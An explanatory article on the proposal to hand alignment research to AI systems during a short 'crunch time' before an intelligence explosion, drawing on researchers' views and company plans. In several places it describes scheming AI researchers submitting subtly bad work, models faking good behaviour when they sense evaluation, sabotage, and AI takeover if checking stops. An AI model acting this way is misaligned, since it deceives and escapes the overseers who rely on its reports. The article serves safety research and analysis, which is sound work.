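# Handing off alignment research to AI systems shortly before an intelligence explosion

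## What the strategy is and where it came from

Handing off alignment research to AI systems is a strategy in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Its proponents expect a short period in which AI systems can do much of the research on AI while people can still oversee them. They want to prepare now by writing research tasks and setting aside the money and computing power to run them. The largest AI companies say they intend something similar but give much less detail about how they would prepare.

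### Alignment and the intelligence explosion

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. Checking is often the harder part. *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions* considers a model that is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in laboratory tests. The model might still behave differently elsewhere, so some alignment researchers study models' internal workings as well as their outputs.

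An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid growth in AI capability, driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI, with each improvement speeding up the research. AI companies mostly call this "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement means an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

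Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI evaluator METR, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* that the AI progress people expected over the next ten, twenty or thirty years might arrive in a year or two, or even in six months. Alignment research done by people would not speed up in the same way. Some of it can't be hurried at all, because confused concepts take years to sort out, and a staff ten times larger does not sort them out ten times faster. After only a few more months of work, human researchers could be responsible for systems decades ahead of the ones they had learned to check.

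The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, calls the runaway process the capability feedback loop and contrasts it with a safety feedback loop, in which more capable AI systems can help with alignment research, risk estimation, and coordination and governance. The handoff strategy tries to get the safety loop running fast enough to keep up with the capability loop. It focuses on what Cotra calls crunch time, when AIs can do much of the research on AI but people can still oversee them.

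### The strategy step by step

Proponents differ over the details. Put together, their proposals come to seven steps:

1. Choose the problems. Some safety work has a long lead time and has to start now. Other work can wait for AI systems that will do it faster.
2. Write the research briefs. A brief is a written task for an automated researcher, meaning an AI agent that plans and runs research with little human help. It gives the question, the context, the permitted methods, the resources and the test of success.
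3. Reserve compute. AI labour runs on computing power, and during crunch time everybody will want it. Somebody has to hold back chips, or the money and contracts to obtain them, for safety research.
4. Watch for the start of crunch time. If the work starts too early, the systems do it badly. If it starts too late, little time remains to use the results.
5. Run the briefs, probably many of them at once.
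6. Check the results. An automated researcher can be wrong in the ways people are wrong. It can also be scheming, which means deliberately pursuing aims its developers do not share while hiding them, and then it has a reason to hand in bad work that looks good.
7. Decide whether to hand over more. That could mean harder briefs or more freedom in the methods, and eventually the choice of what to work on.

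The last three steps repeat, and the AIs take on a larger share of the work each time if the checks go well. The first three happen before anyone knows when crunch time will come. They are the main difference between this strategy and a company simply using whatever AI it has for safety work as it goes along.

### Where the idea came from

An early version appeared in Holden Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted people to work out how hard alignment is likely to be, and in an appendix he suggested that they write up an "anytime alignment" strategy. The writer imagines suddenly learning that somebody could build transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) within a few months using today's techniques, then describes the specific practices a developer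 should follow. Karnofsky's sample plan is roughly to train an AI for one helpful task, such as a particular kind of safety research, trying sandbox experiments first and continuing until the right behaviour appears, and then to train more broadly while limiting what the AI may do. The writer finishes by estimating the probability of catastrophe under the plan and inviting criticism of it.

Karnofsky meant this as a way of estimating difficulty, so it didn't matter whether anybody would use the document. Six months later he published something close to the write-up he had asked for, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). It goes through the available strategies and why each might or might not work, drawing heavily on conversations with Cotra, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman.

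The term "endgame safety" is a little newer and began as a warning. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes used it for safety work that people could not or did not do ahead of time, and so have to do just before, or even after, someone is running AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Byrnes thought some of this was unavoidable, since nobody can test the final source code line by line before it exists. He objected to people using this point to justify rushing towards the endgame or moving resources out of present research.

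The researchers in Byrnes's endgame are human, and much of his pessimism is about how slowly people can be hired, trained and persuaded. In the comments, a reader raised two worries about AI researchers, and both still apply. The reader argued that if AIs do most research in the final years, much depends on what proportion of them work on alignment. The reader also distrusted the plan of Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, and expected it to automate the alignment work that is easy to automate and leave the central problems untouched.

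Leike's plan became official in July 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent systems. It would first learn how to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use that researcher to solve the rest. OpenAI pledged computing power to the team. Both leaders left in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic. The plan focused almost entirely on making the automated researcher trustworthy and included comparatively little about preparing tasks for it.

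### Cotra's statement of the plan

Cotra gave the fullest general statement of the strategy in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025 and released in February 2026. She said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan publicly to involve AIs more and more in safety work as the AIs get better. Some of the companies are more explicit than others about expecting a distinct crunch time.

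Her own version covers more than alignment. When an intelligence explosion begins, she wants society to redirect as much AI labour as it can from making AI more capable to protective work, which for her includes finding and patching software vulnerabilities, defending against engineered diseases and improving collective decisions. All of this work depends on alignment, because it requires AIs that do what people ask.

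Cotra thinks the plan can work only if AIs become really useful for safety research some time before they become uncontrollable, and if people notice when they become useful. If a system could go from ordinary to superintelligent within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, summarises her estimate of the window between useful and uncontrollable AI as perhaps a year or less.

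The AIs also have to be good at the right things. Cotra can imagine AIs whose only talent is a narrow part of AI research, such as making the next generation learn from less data. A company would then know that crunch time had come but have no AI able to do the work it wanted to hand off. Alignment is less likely to have this problem than most of the work on her list, because a big part of it resembles ordinary machine-learning research, where current models are already strong. She is less confident about moral philosophy or policy design. As a partial solution, she suggests that AIs that excel at AI research could spend some of their effort on filling the gaps in their own skills.

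She guesses that the plan is most likely to fail because the companies simply don't carry it out, rather than because of technical difficulty. They had given no figure for the share of AI labour they would move to safety, and each will have competitors close behind at the critical moment. In her example, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able workers might put 100 of them on safety, which could be more than it had before but still far too few for the pace of events.

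Another objection is that the plan is circular, since it asks an AI that nobody trusts to make AI trustworthy. Cotra replies that the plan starts from not knowing whether the AIs are aligned. People would need control techniques, which are ways of getting useful work from an AI that might be hostile, before they could rely on its output. She also denies that alignment research is uniquely risky to give such a system, because a misaligned AI that wanted the option of threatening people with a pathogen would have just as much reason to sabotage biodefence.

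Wiblin asked why people shouldn't just pause instead. Cotra hopes for a pause, or something like one, just before an intelligence explosion. She sees pausing as a matter of degree, since the share of AI labour that goes into improving AI can be anywhere from nearly all to none. Handoff, in her view, is what people would do with the time. She thinks it might even be worth advancing capabilities slightly further if that produced systems that were much better at defence and still controllable.

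### Assistance, briefs and full deference

"Using AI to align AI" can mean at least three arrangements, and they call for very different amounts of trust.

The mildest version is AI assistance to human researchers, in which a person runs the project, gives parts of it to AI agents and corrects them along the way. This is now routine. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The agents still needed steering. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

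When agents execute a prepared brief, people set the question and the test of success, then leave the agents to do the work. OpenAI's "research intern" roughly fits this description. The company says it has now reached this stage, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic ran a clearer example in 2026. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the agents proposed hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared findings among themselves. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. With a brief, people exercise much of their judgement before the work begins, and a badly chosen test of success can spoil all the work that follows.

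Full deference means letting AI systems do nearly all the safety work and make the strategic decisions, with people no longer checking most of it. Few people propose starting there, but Cotra explains why a company might drift into it. Extremely fast progress would require AIs to do most of the management, approval and review as well, because humans doing those jobs would hold everything to human speed. She would therefore like companies to report the fraction of their code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed. She argues that checking everything slows the research down, but not checking gives the AIs the power to take over.

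Anthropic describes a different ladder, based on how employees gain seniority. A junior engineer fixes a broken button that someone else has reported, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. This ladder is a good guide to how much an AI can do alone, but it doesn't cover who checks the work. An AI could choose its own research problems while people still examined every result before acting on it, which would fall well short of full deference. Productivity figures from the companies are evidence about assistance and, to some extent, about briefs, but they are very little evidence about whether anyone could safely stop checking.

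### What the companies now say they intend

OpenAI has the most definite aim. It wants to build, by March 2028, an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" on both deep learning and alignment. In *Built for broad benefit*, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) put this first among the company's three goals. They argue that alignment is a hard research problem and that sufficient progress will require AIs that test ideas and find mistakes alongside people. They also call automating everything dangerous, which seems to rule out full deference as a goal. Still, Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as able to set its own research questions with less human supervision, which goes some way beyond carrying out assigned tasks.

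OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement and cannot assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Its *AI progress and recommendations* holds that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. *An alien mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's more recent warnings, concludes that he is ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers, together with voluntary slowdowns and coordination over the pace of development. Neither of OpenAI's two 2026 documents gives the share of the automated researcher's time that would go to alignment, so Cotra's complaint from 2025 still applies.

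Anthropic has described a line of research more than a plan with dates. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it notes that its models already help to develop their successors, and asks whether they could also help alignment researchers, or even help to align themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* announced more work on automating alignment post-training (the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour) for production-grade models. Anthropic takes its early results as a sign that this could soon become practical.

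The descriptions of Google DeepMind's plan come from outside the company. Cotra names the company alongside the other two. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in June 2026 that he thought all three were relying on versions of the same three methods: training the model to have a good character, having models help supervise models so that supervision keeps up (scalable oversight), and monitoring closely for bad behaviour. In Irving's description the AIs mainly supervise, whereas in Cotra's they also do research. A company could rely heavily on AI supervision, hand over hardly any alignment research, and still truthfully say that it planned to use AI to make AI safe.

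### Who is for it and who is against

Altman and Pachocki favour automating alignment research because they doubt that people can make enough progress without it. Cotra favours it because societies have often used a new technology against the problems it created, as police forces did with cars and computers, though she considers this case much harder. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that the difficulty of judging AI-produced research also slows the automation of capabilities research, because this gives companies a strong reason to solve the problem. He warns that they may solve it too late in an intelligence explosion to help.

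Byrnes accepts that some safety work must come late but rejects relying on it, because the people doing it then will have too little time. Irving thinks the companies' mixture could work but sees no strong argument that it will, since all the evidence comes from models that are not yet superhuman. He wants governments to slow development now. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, signed a petition for a ban on superintelligence because he thinks people understand AIs too poorly to bet on a good outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued to Rodriguez and Cox in July 2026 for roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, to allow more time to solve alignment.

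On that last point, Cotra is closer to the critics than one might expect of a supporter. Given a clear warning, she would vote to stretch a one-year transition to ten years or longer, though she would still want AIs to do much of the research during that time.

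## What to do now and what to leave for later AI systems

The first step of the strategy is to split the research between people now and AI systems later. Suppose an engineering-heavy project would take a team a year today, but AI agents could do it in a few weeks two years from now. If nobody needs the result before then, the team should probably write a plan for the project, leave it for the agents, and use the year to work on something the agents will be worse at. The risk is that there will be no usable result when it is needed, because the agents are available later than expected, do the work badly or aren't given the computing power for it.

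A cruder rule would be to work only on research that will produce useful results before very capable AI arrives. That would include methods for controlling current models but exclude most work on mathematical theories of agency. Some of the people who work on those theories think the rule is wrong.

### Unfinished research as a guide for AIs

Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that people should keep working on problems they would need decades to finish alone, even if they expect powerful AI within a few years. AI systems that later take over the research will need direction, and people can direct them well only towards lines of research that somebody already partly understands. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can serve as a prompt for these systems, and without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to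 pursue.

Nesov was mainly thinking of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) and AI control more plausibly have short-term uses, so the case for working on them depends less on this argument. The argument doesn't depend on powerful AI being likely to arrive slowly. If anything, a fast arrival makes partial progress more urgent, because only a few years or months remain to make it.

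Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but asked how much better, and what other work it would displace. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. The reply doesn't explain how that figure was reached, and whether the research is still worth doing also depends on how valuable it was to begin with. A theory project that was once twenty times as valuable as the next-best safety work would still be twice as valuable after a tenfold cut, but one that was only twice as valuable would now be a fifth as valuable. For Charbel-Raphaël, time spent on deep theory is taken from that next-best work, which includes governance and empirical research on existing models.

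The same reply raised the possibility that current agent foundations research is misguided. If so, passing it to AIs could entrench bad ideas, and it might be better to give them less but higher-quality guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists have an interest in finding that their work still matters. That suspicion is fair, and it justifies having someone else estimate the work's value, but not assuming that it has none.

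Other readers questioned whether anyone could trust the AIs. Kajus called this a big "if". Haiku wrote that the AI people want as an assistant is misaligned, that safety research is far behind capabilities research and could not win even from an equal start, and that the argument mainly makes researchers feel better about what they already do. These objections apply to handoff in general, and an unfinished agenda doesn't resolve them. Its only benefit here is that a person who knows the subject is more likely to notice when an AI's contribution to it is wrong.

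The commenter Mis-Understandings wrote that research that suits people may not suit AIs. In the commenter's view, it is awkward to ask AIs to develop ways of hiding information from AIs. It is also awkward to give them work that is hard to judge, because people should presume less good faith from an AI researcher than from a human one. The commenter thought the most valuable preparation was to find a way to verify an approach and to get early evidence about whether it would work at all. David Manheim replied that people could still usefully study the awkward topics with AI if they set a higher bar.

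Nikola Jurkovic assumed that AIs might finish alignment researchers' work and asked what the researchers should then do differently. Agents will pursue a research agenda only if someone with authority over them wants it pursued, so Jurkovic thought researchers with long-term bets should put a lot of effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. John Wentworth objected that outsiders can prompt near-frontier models themselves, though that depends on who will have the compute. There may also be a period when agents are very good at carrying out research but poor at managing it. Companies would then want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and would be less likely to hire people without recognisable credentials or good relations with those companies. Jurkovic also thought engineering-heavy projects should wait until engineering takes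 little effort.

Jurkovic noticed that these recommendations conflict, because an engineering-heavy result may be what earns credibility. The recommendations also change Nesov's advice considerably, since a theorist who followed them would spend less time on the theory and more on explaining it to the people who will control the agents.

### The cost of waiting

Byrnes's *"Endgame safety" for AGI* argues against hurrying towards powerful AI to start on the safety work that needs it. Bringing the endgame forward by some years is like putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for those years, which would be strictly worse than letting them work through that time and carry on afterwards.

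The handoff strategy is closer to another argument that Byrnes rejects, which is that resources should be saved for later researchers because they will know much more about the technology. He agrees that they will know more, but argues that a researcher who can reproduce a dangerous behaviour may still not know how to fix it, or may apply a patch that only teaches the system not to get caught. The right fix might be to abandon the approach and start again, and by then there would be no time. Early hints about safety can still influence which kind of AI people build, but once one approach is nearly finished, a safer alternative has little chance of catching up.

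AI labour removes some of the difficulties that Byrnes saw, because a company can copy an AI in minutes. Copies help less when the work has to be done in sequence. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a deep theoretical problem may need three or four leaps, each hard to imagine before the previous one. A hundred AIs working in parallel would make the first leap sooner, but they would all then have to look for the second. Any leap that people make now leaves fewer for the AIs to make later.

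The reader of Byrnes who worried about how many AI researchers would work on alignment also gave a rough calculation in favour of starting sooner. Three companies had the most powerful models at the time, and one of them, Anthropic, focused largely on safety. If research became automated at once, about a third of it might go to safety. If two large technology companies and three start-ups caught up first, the share might fall to an eighth, so waiting could be worse. The calculation assumes that the companies are equal in size and that one does only safety research while the rest do none, and the reader expected the real share to be higher. But it does raise a possibility that the hibernation comparison leaves out, that people will wake up in a less careful world.

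### When early expertise multiplies AI output

Much of this disagreement is about how human and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simplified models. In the additive model, alignment takes a certain amount of research, people do some of it and AIs do more, and all that matters is whether the total is enough. In the multiplicative model, people supervise AI researchers, and their ability to direct and judge the AIs' work limits how much use they can make of it. On that view, expertise built today is worth ten times as much in research output during crunch time, though the post doesn't derive that figure.

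To illustrate how much the models differ, suppose ten researchers spend two years on a problem before crunch time, or 20 researcher-years in total. AIs then put the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-years into it during crunch time.

If the contributions simply add, the early work raises the total from 1,000 to 1,020 person-years, a gain of 2%. In a crunch time lasting a year, the AIs would redo the ten people's two years of work in about a week.

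Now suppose AI work counts only when people have directed it at the right question and can tell whether the answer is any good. Without the early research, they manage this for 10% of the AI labour, or 100 researcher-years. With it, they manage 20%, or 200 researcher-years, and the 20 researcher-years of early research still count. The total is 220 instead of 100, so each early researcher-year adds six to the total. For a tenfold return, the early research would have to raise the useful share to 28%.

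| Assumption | Total without early work | Total with early work | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work simply adds | 1,000 | 1,020 | 20 |
| Early work raises the useful share of AI labour from 10% to 20% | 100 | 220 | 120 |
| Early work raises the useful share from 10% to 11% | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| The share rises from 10% to 20%, but after a tenth of the labour AIs direct themselves and make 90% of the rest useful | 820 | 850 | 30 |
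| The early work is mistaken and lowers the share from 10% to 5% | 100 | 50 | −50 |

Early expertise is worth a lot only if it substantially improves people's judgement and if that judgement stays scarce for most of crunch time. One commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* disputed the second condition, because they didn't expect the skill of a good doctoral supervisor to be the bottleneck for long. They thought companies' inability to run their more powerful models safely would be a more lasting limit, so work on scalable oversight would help more, and would help with every researcher's preferred problem at once. Another commenter objected that nobody can measure the "chance of catastrophe" that better oversight is meant to hold constant. The first commenter answered that a safety team can at least say whether two particular deployment plans worry it equally.

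The mistaken agenda in the table represents Charbel-Raphaël's worry about entrenchment. In the additive model, a bad agenda wastes the 20 researcher-years that went into it but does no further harm. In the multiplicative model, it also misdirects the AIs, which in this example halves the useful output. The multiplicative model therefore makes Nesov's case strongest but also makes a wrong agenda most harmful. It is also more worrying overall, since even good preparation gives a total of only 220, compared with 1,020 in the additive model.

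The volume of AI output complicates both models. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), it could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If people can read and judge only 100 researcher-years of work, then doubling AI labour from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years leaves the useful total at 100. Expertise would help only by letting people read faster or make better choices about what to read.

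*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test, and its results favour the additive model for one kind of problem. The study asked Claude agents to devise training methods to reduce measurable faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy. In 30 runs the agents started from a human researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The human ideas, which came from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, did not improve the results. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

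Human steering added nothing here, but people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and both sets of agents had read the same published literature. Chen and colleagues point out that their comparison therefore doesn't test whether human ideas help at all. They had also picked faults that public benchmarks already measure, and much of alignment has no such benchmarks.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) argues that AI is quickly automating technical execution, so the bottleneck is moving to formalisation, which has no benchmarks. Formalisation means turning a vague concern into a question precise enough to work on, such as defining "deceptive alignment" so exactly that somebody could write a test for it and be confident that the test measured the right thing. An AI can suggest twenty definitions, but Africa thinks people will still have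 to judge which one captures the concern. In March 2026 he expected AI to speed up formalisation perhaps twofold, with no step change for 18 months. A senior researcher's sense of direction would become more valuable as execution gets easier.

He calls his quantitative evidence for this "thin" and asks readers to tell him of any good benchmark for formalisation. He also allows that a breakthrough in checking alignment claims could suddenly make formalisation automatable too, which would be the case in the table where AIs take over the directing early.

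Together, these results suggest that the additive and multiplicative models apply to different problems. Once a fault can be measured well, further human work on it mostly adds to what AIs do, and the AIs will soon contribute far more. Human understanding may multiply what AIs can do while a problem is still vague. The most valuable early work might therefore be making vague problems measurable. A reply to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* listed this as a priority before crunch time, alongside scalable oversight and work that AIs will struggle to speed up, such as policy.

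### Work with a long lead time

Some things take a long time however many AIs are available. Cotra suggested to 80,000 Hours that people should ask what the AIs of crunch time will be worst at compared with people today. Those AIs will think faster and understand the situation better than anyone does now, so what people can usefully contribute in advance is mostly work that has to start early. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reached a similar view in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). Between them and one of Nesov's readers, the list looks roughly like this:

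- Physical work, especially security. Hobbhahn expects single improvements to hardware and physical security to take months or years. Cotra's example is stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines. An AI might design a good mask and still be little help in manufacturing billions of them.
- Institutional habits. Changing an organisation's culture usually takes months or years, and Hobbhahn thinks advanced AI may call for a mentality closer to a military's than a start-up's.
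- Agreement inside companies. A safety method that needs training at full scale will compete for compute when everybody wants it, and its supporters need to have won that argument beforehand. Cotra adds that large companies are bad at abrupt changes. She would like them to raise the amount of AI labour they give to safety steadily, so that the final jump isn't huge.
- Public and diplomatic agreement. The idea of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development might take years to become familiar enough for anyone to ask AIs to work out the details. People from both countries would still have to meet and decide.
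- Data about slow processes. A reader of Nesov, avturchin, gave the example of research on ageing. An AI can analyse decades of measurements quickly, but only if somebody spent the decades collecting them. An alignment counterpart might be records of how models behave over long deployments.

Hobbhahn also stresses that some of the work has to be done before the rest. A model that realises it is being evaluated might fake good behaviour, so researchers need ways to detect or reduce that awareness before they can rely on alignment tests. Likewise, a developer who wants one model to monitor another must first show that the monitor is trustworthy. Early steps like these are bad ones to postpone, even if AIs would eventually do them faster, because the later steps have to wait for them.

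Once AIs are as good at safety research as the best people, he expects them to make almost all of today's preparation obsolete. He still wants it done, for a head start of a few months or years, so that each AI system can help with the safety of its successor straight away. He thinks a period of between three months and three years might largely decide how AI turns out, so even a few months would matter a lot. In fields that he expects automation to affect very strongly, he suggests that researchers spend a meaningful part of their time writing proposals instead of carrying them out.

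### What can wait for aligned superintelligence

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, ask a broader version of the question in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They begin with a sceptic's view that only alignment needs preparation, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them.

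They accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today helps only in the years before that happens, because AI will soon accomplish far more than the early effort did. Nanotechnology will probably also come late enough to leave for now, though they would like a few people to become experts in it.

By their test, any other problem cannot wait if it will arrive before there is a superintelligence able to help with it. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and nobody else could use a later, better AI to reverse the takeover, because the group would control that AI. A problem also cannot wait if it arrives late but the chance to deal with it closes early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and new institutions take years to negotiate. Some bargains are possible only while nobody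 knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share.

An aligned superintelligence can't help align the first superintelligence, so people can't leave the whole alignment problem until one exists. They can postpone only the work that weaker AIs will be able to do in time, and relying on those AIs is much less comfortable than relying on an aligned superintelligence. Handoff can work only if that share of the work is large.

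*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives a reason to do groundwork now on problems that people plan to leave to later AI systems. Good data, well-scoped questions and software for running AIs on them can all make AI useful for a problem sooner. Research briefs are this kind of groundwork. During an intelligence explosion, getting AI help even a few months earlier could mean a huge amount of extra AI labour, or could mean that the help arrives before the problem it is meant to address.

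### Whether short timelines offer more leverage

People who postpone work are also betting on when AI will arrive. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the common view that everyone should plan for an early arrival because fewer people are ready for it and the danger of an AI takeover is greater. "Leverage" here means how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. The note compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, in 2035 and in 2045.

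The value of work to prevent takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The note gives two separate estimates of how good that future would be, one 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027 and the other 54% higher. The 2027 scenario was worse mostly because a handful of people might end up with nearly all power, and the 2045 scenario mostly because China and other authoritarian states would play a larger role. If a future without takeover is about 50% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would have more leverage in 2027 only if they could cut it by more than 1.5 points then.

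The inputs are very uncertain. The authors say several are guesses whose reasoning they can't lay out, and that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They agree on the direction, but in every scenario one rates the value of the future three to five times as high as the other does. The idea of multiplying by the value of the future is more useful than the percentages.

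Forethought's argument about who should plan for which date is more convincing. Experienced researchers who can start immediately probably have the most influence if AI comes early, because skilled people will then be scarcer than money. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are also most useful in that case, which favours writing briefs soon. Funders, however, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well with little warning, while a slower arrival would probably give them a longer period in which to hire AI researchers of roughly human ability. Unlike people, those researchers would all be equally skilled, and a funder could hire as many as it could pay for.

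## Deciding when to start

The strategy needs a period when AI systems can do useful alignment research but are not yet too dangerous to use. That period has to be long enough to run the research, check it and apply the results.

The time available for handing off alignment research runs from when people notice that AIs have become useful for it to when the AIs become too dangerous. If people notice three months late, they lose as much time as if the dangerous systems had arrived three months sooner. AIs also become useful for different kinds of work at different times. They may be good at running experiments years before they can judge a research agenda, but they become too dangerous at roughly the same time for both, so the work they master last gets the least time.

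### How long the interval might be

Cotra estimates that perhaps a year or less will pass between AI automating AI research and the arrival of superintelligence that nobody can control. She was less definite elsewhere in her interview with Wiblin, mentioning possible windows of 12 months, two years and six years. Hobbhahn's range of three months to three years is for the period that might largely decide how AI turns out, which may not be the same period. These are informal judgements, and the differences between them matter a lot. A project that takes agents two weeks to run and people ten weeks to check would fill Hobbhahn's shortest period, but a team could do twelve such projects in succession in his longest.

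When to start depends largely on whether progress would keep accelerating once AIs did the AI R&D. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) by asking what would happen if software improved but the number of chips stayed fixed.

Better software gives a company more and better AI researchers on the same chips. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of software quality takes more research than the one before. Eth and Davidson compare the two effects using r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. When AIs do the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

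Suppose that AIs do all the research and that their labour grows in proportion to software quality. After one doubling of quality, they work twice as fast. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last. If the first took six months, the second would take less than five and the third less than four. The infinite series would finish in about 29 months, though real progress would reach some physical limit first. With r = 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last. Eth and Davidson thought it quite plausible that r is above 1, based on the history of algorithmic progress.

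The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, which need compute. Suppose labour and compute matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. With compute fixed, doubling the labour raises effort by only 41%, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. With r at 1.5, which produced an explosion above, each doubling now takes 12% longer than the last. Compute could also limit research more than this, so that even unlimited labour would make it only a few times faster.

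Even without an intelligence explosion, automating AI research could make AI progress much faster than it is today. The time available for alignment research would then be short by ordinary standards, but it would not keep shrinking as people tried to use it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

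Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The public part of the calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

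METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make major advances in the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, though they can still debate the graph. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that the data fit a single large jump with the Claude Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On this reading, progress still accelerates, but by less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public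 models could see just a jump, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

A doubling of overall progress probably means that AI speeds up the researchers themselves by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and compute growth did not speed up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. Researchers have also used up the easier ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times, though she is very uncertain.

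Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but this is weak confirmation of a tenfold speed-up. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise in code per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

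If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. The findings persuaded him that better models add far more research labour than he had thought. They also count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. But a twofold speed-up doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. He adds that some algorithms may work, or be discoverable, only at larger training scales. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but still "far from inevitable".

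### What pretraining loss adds

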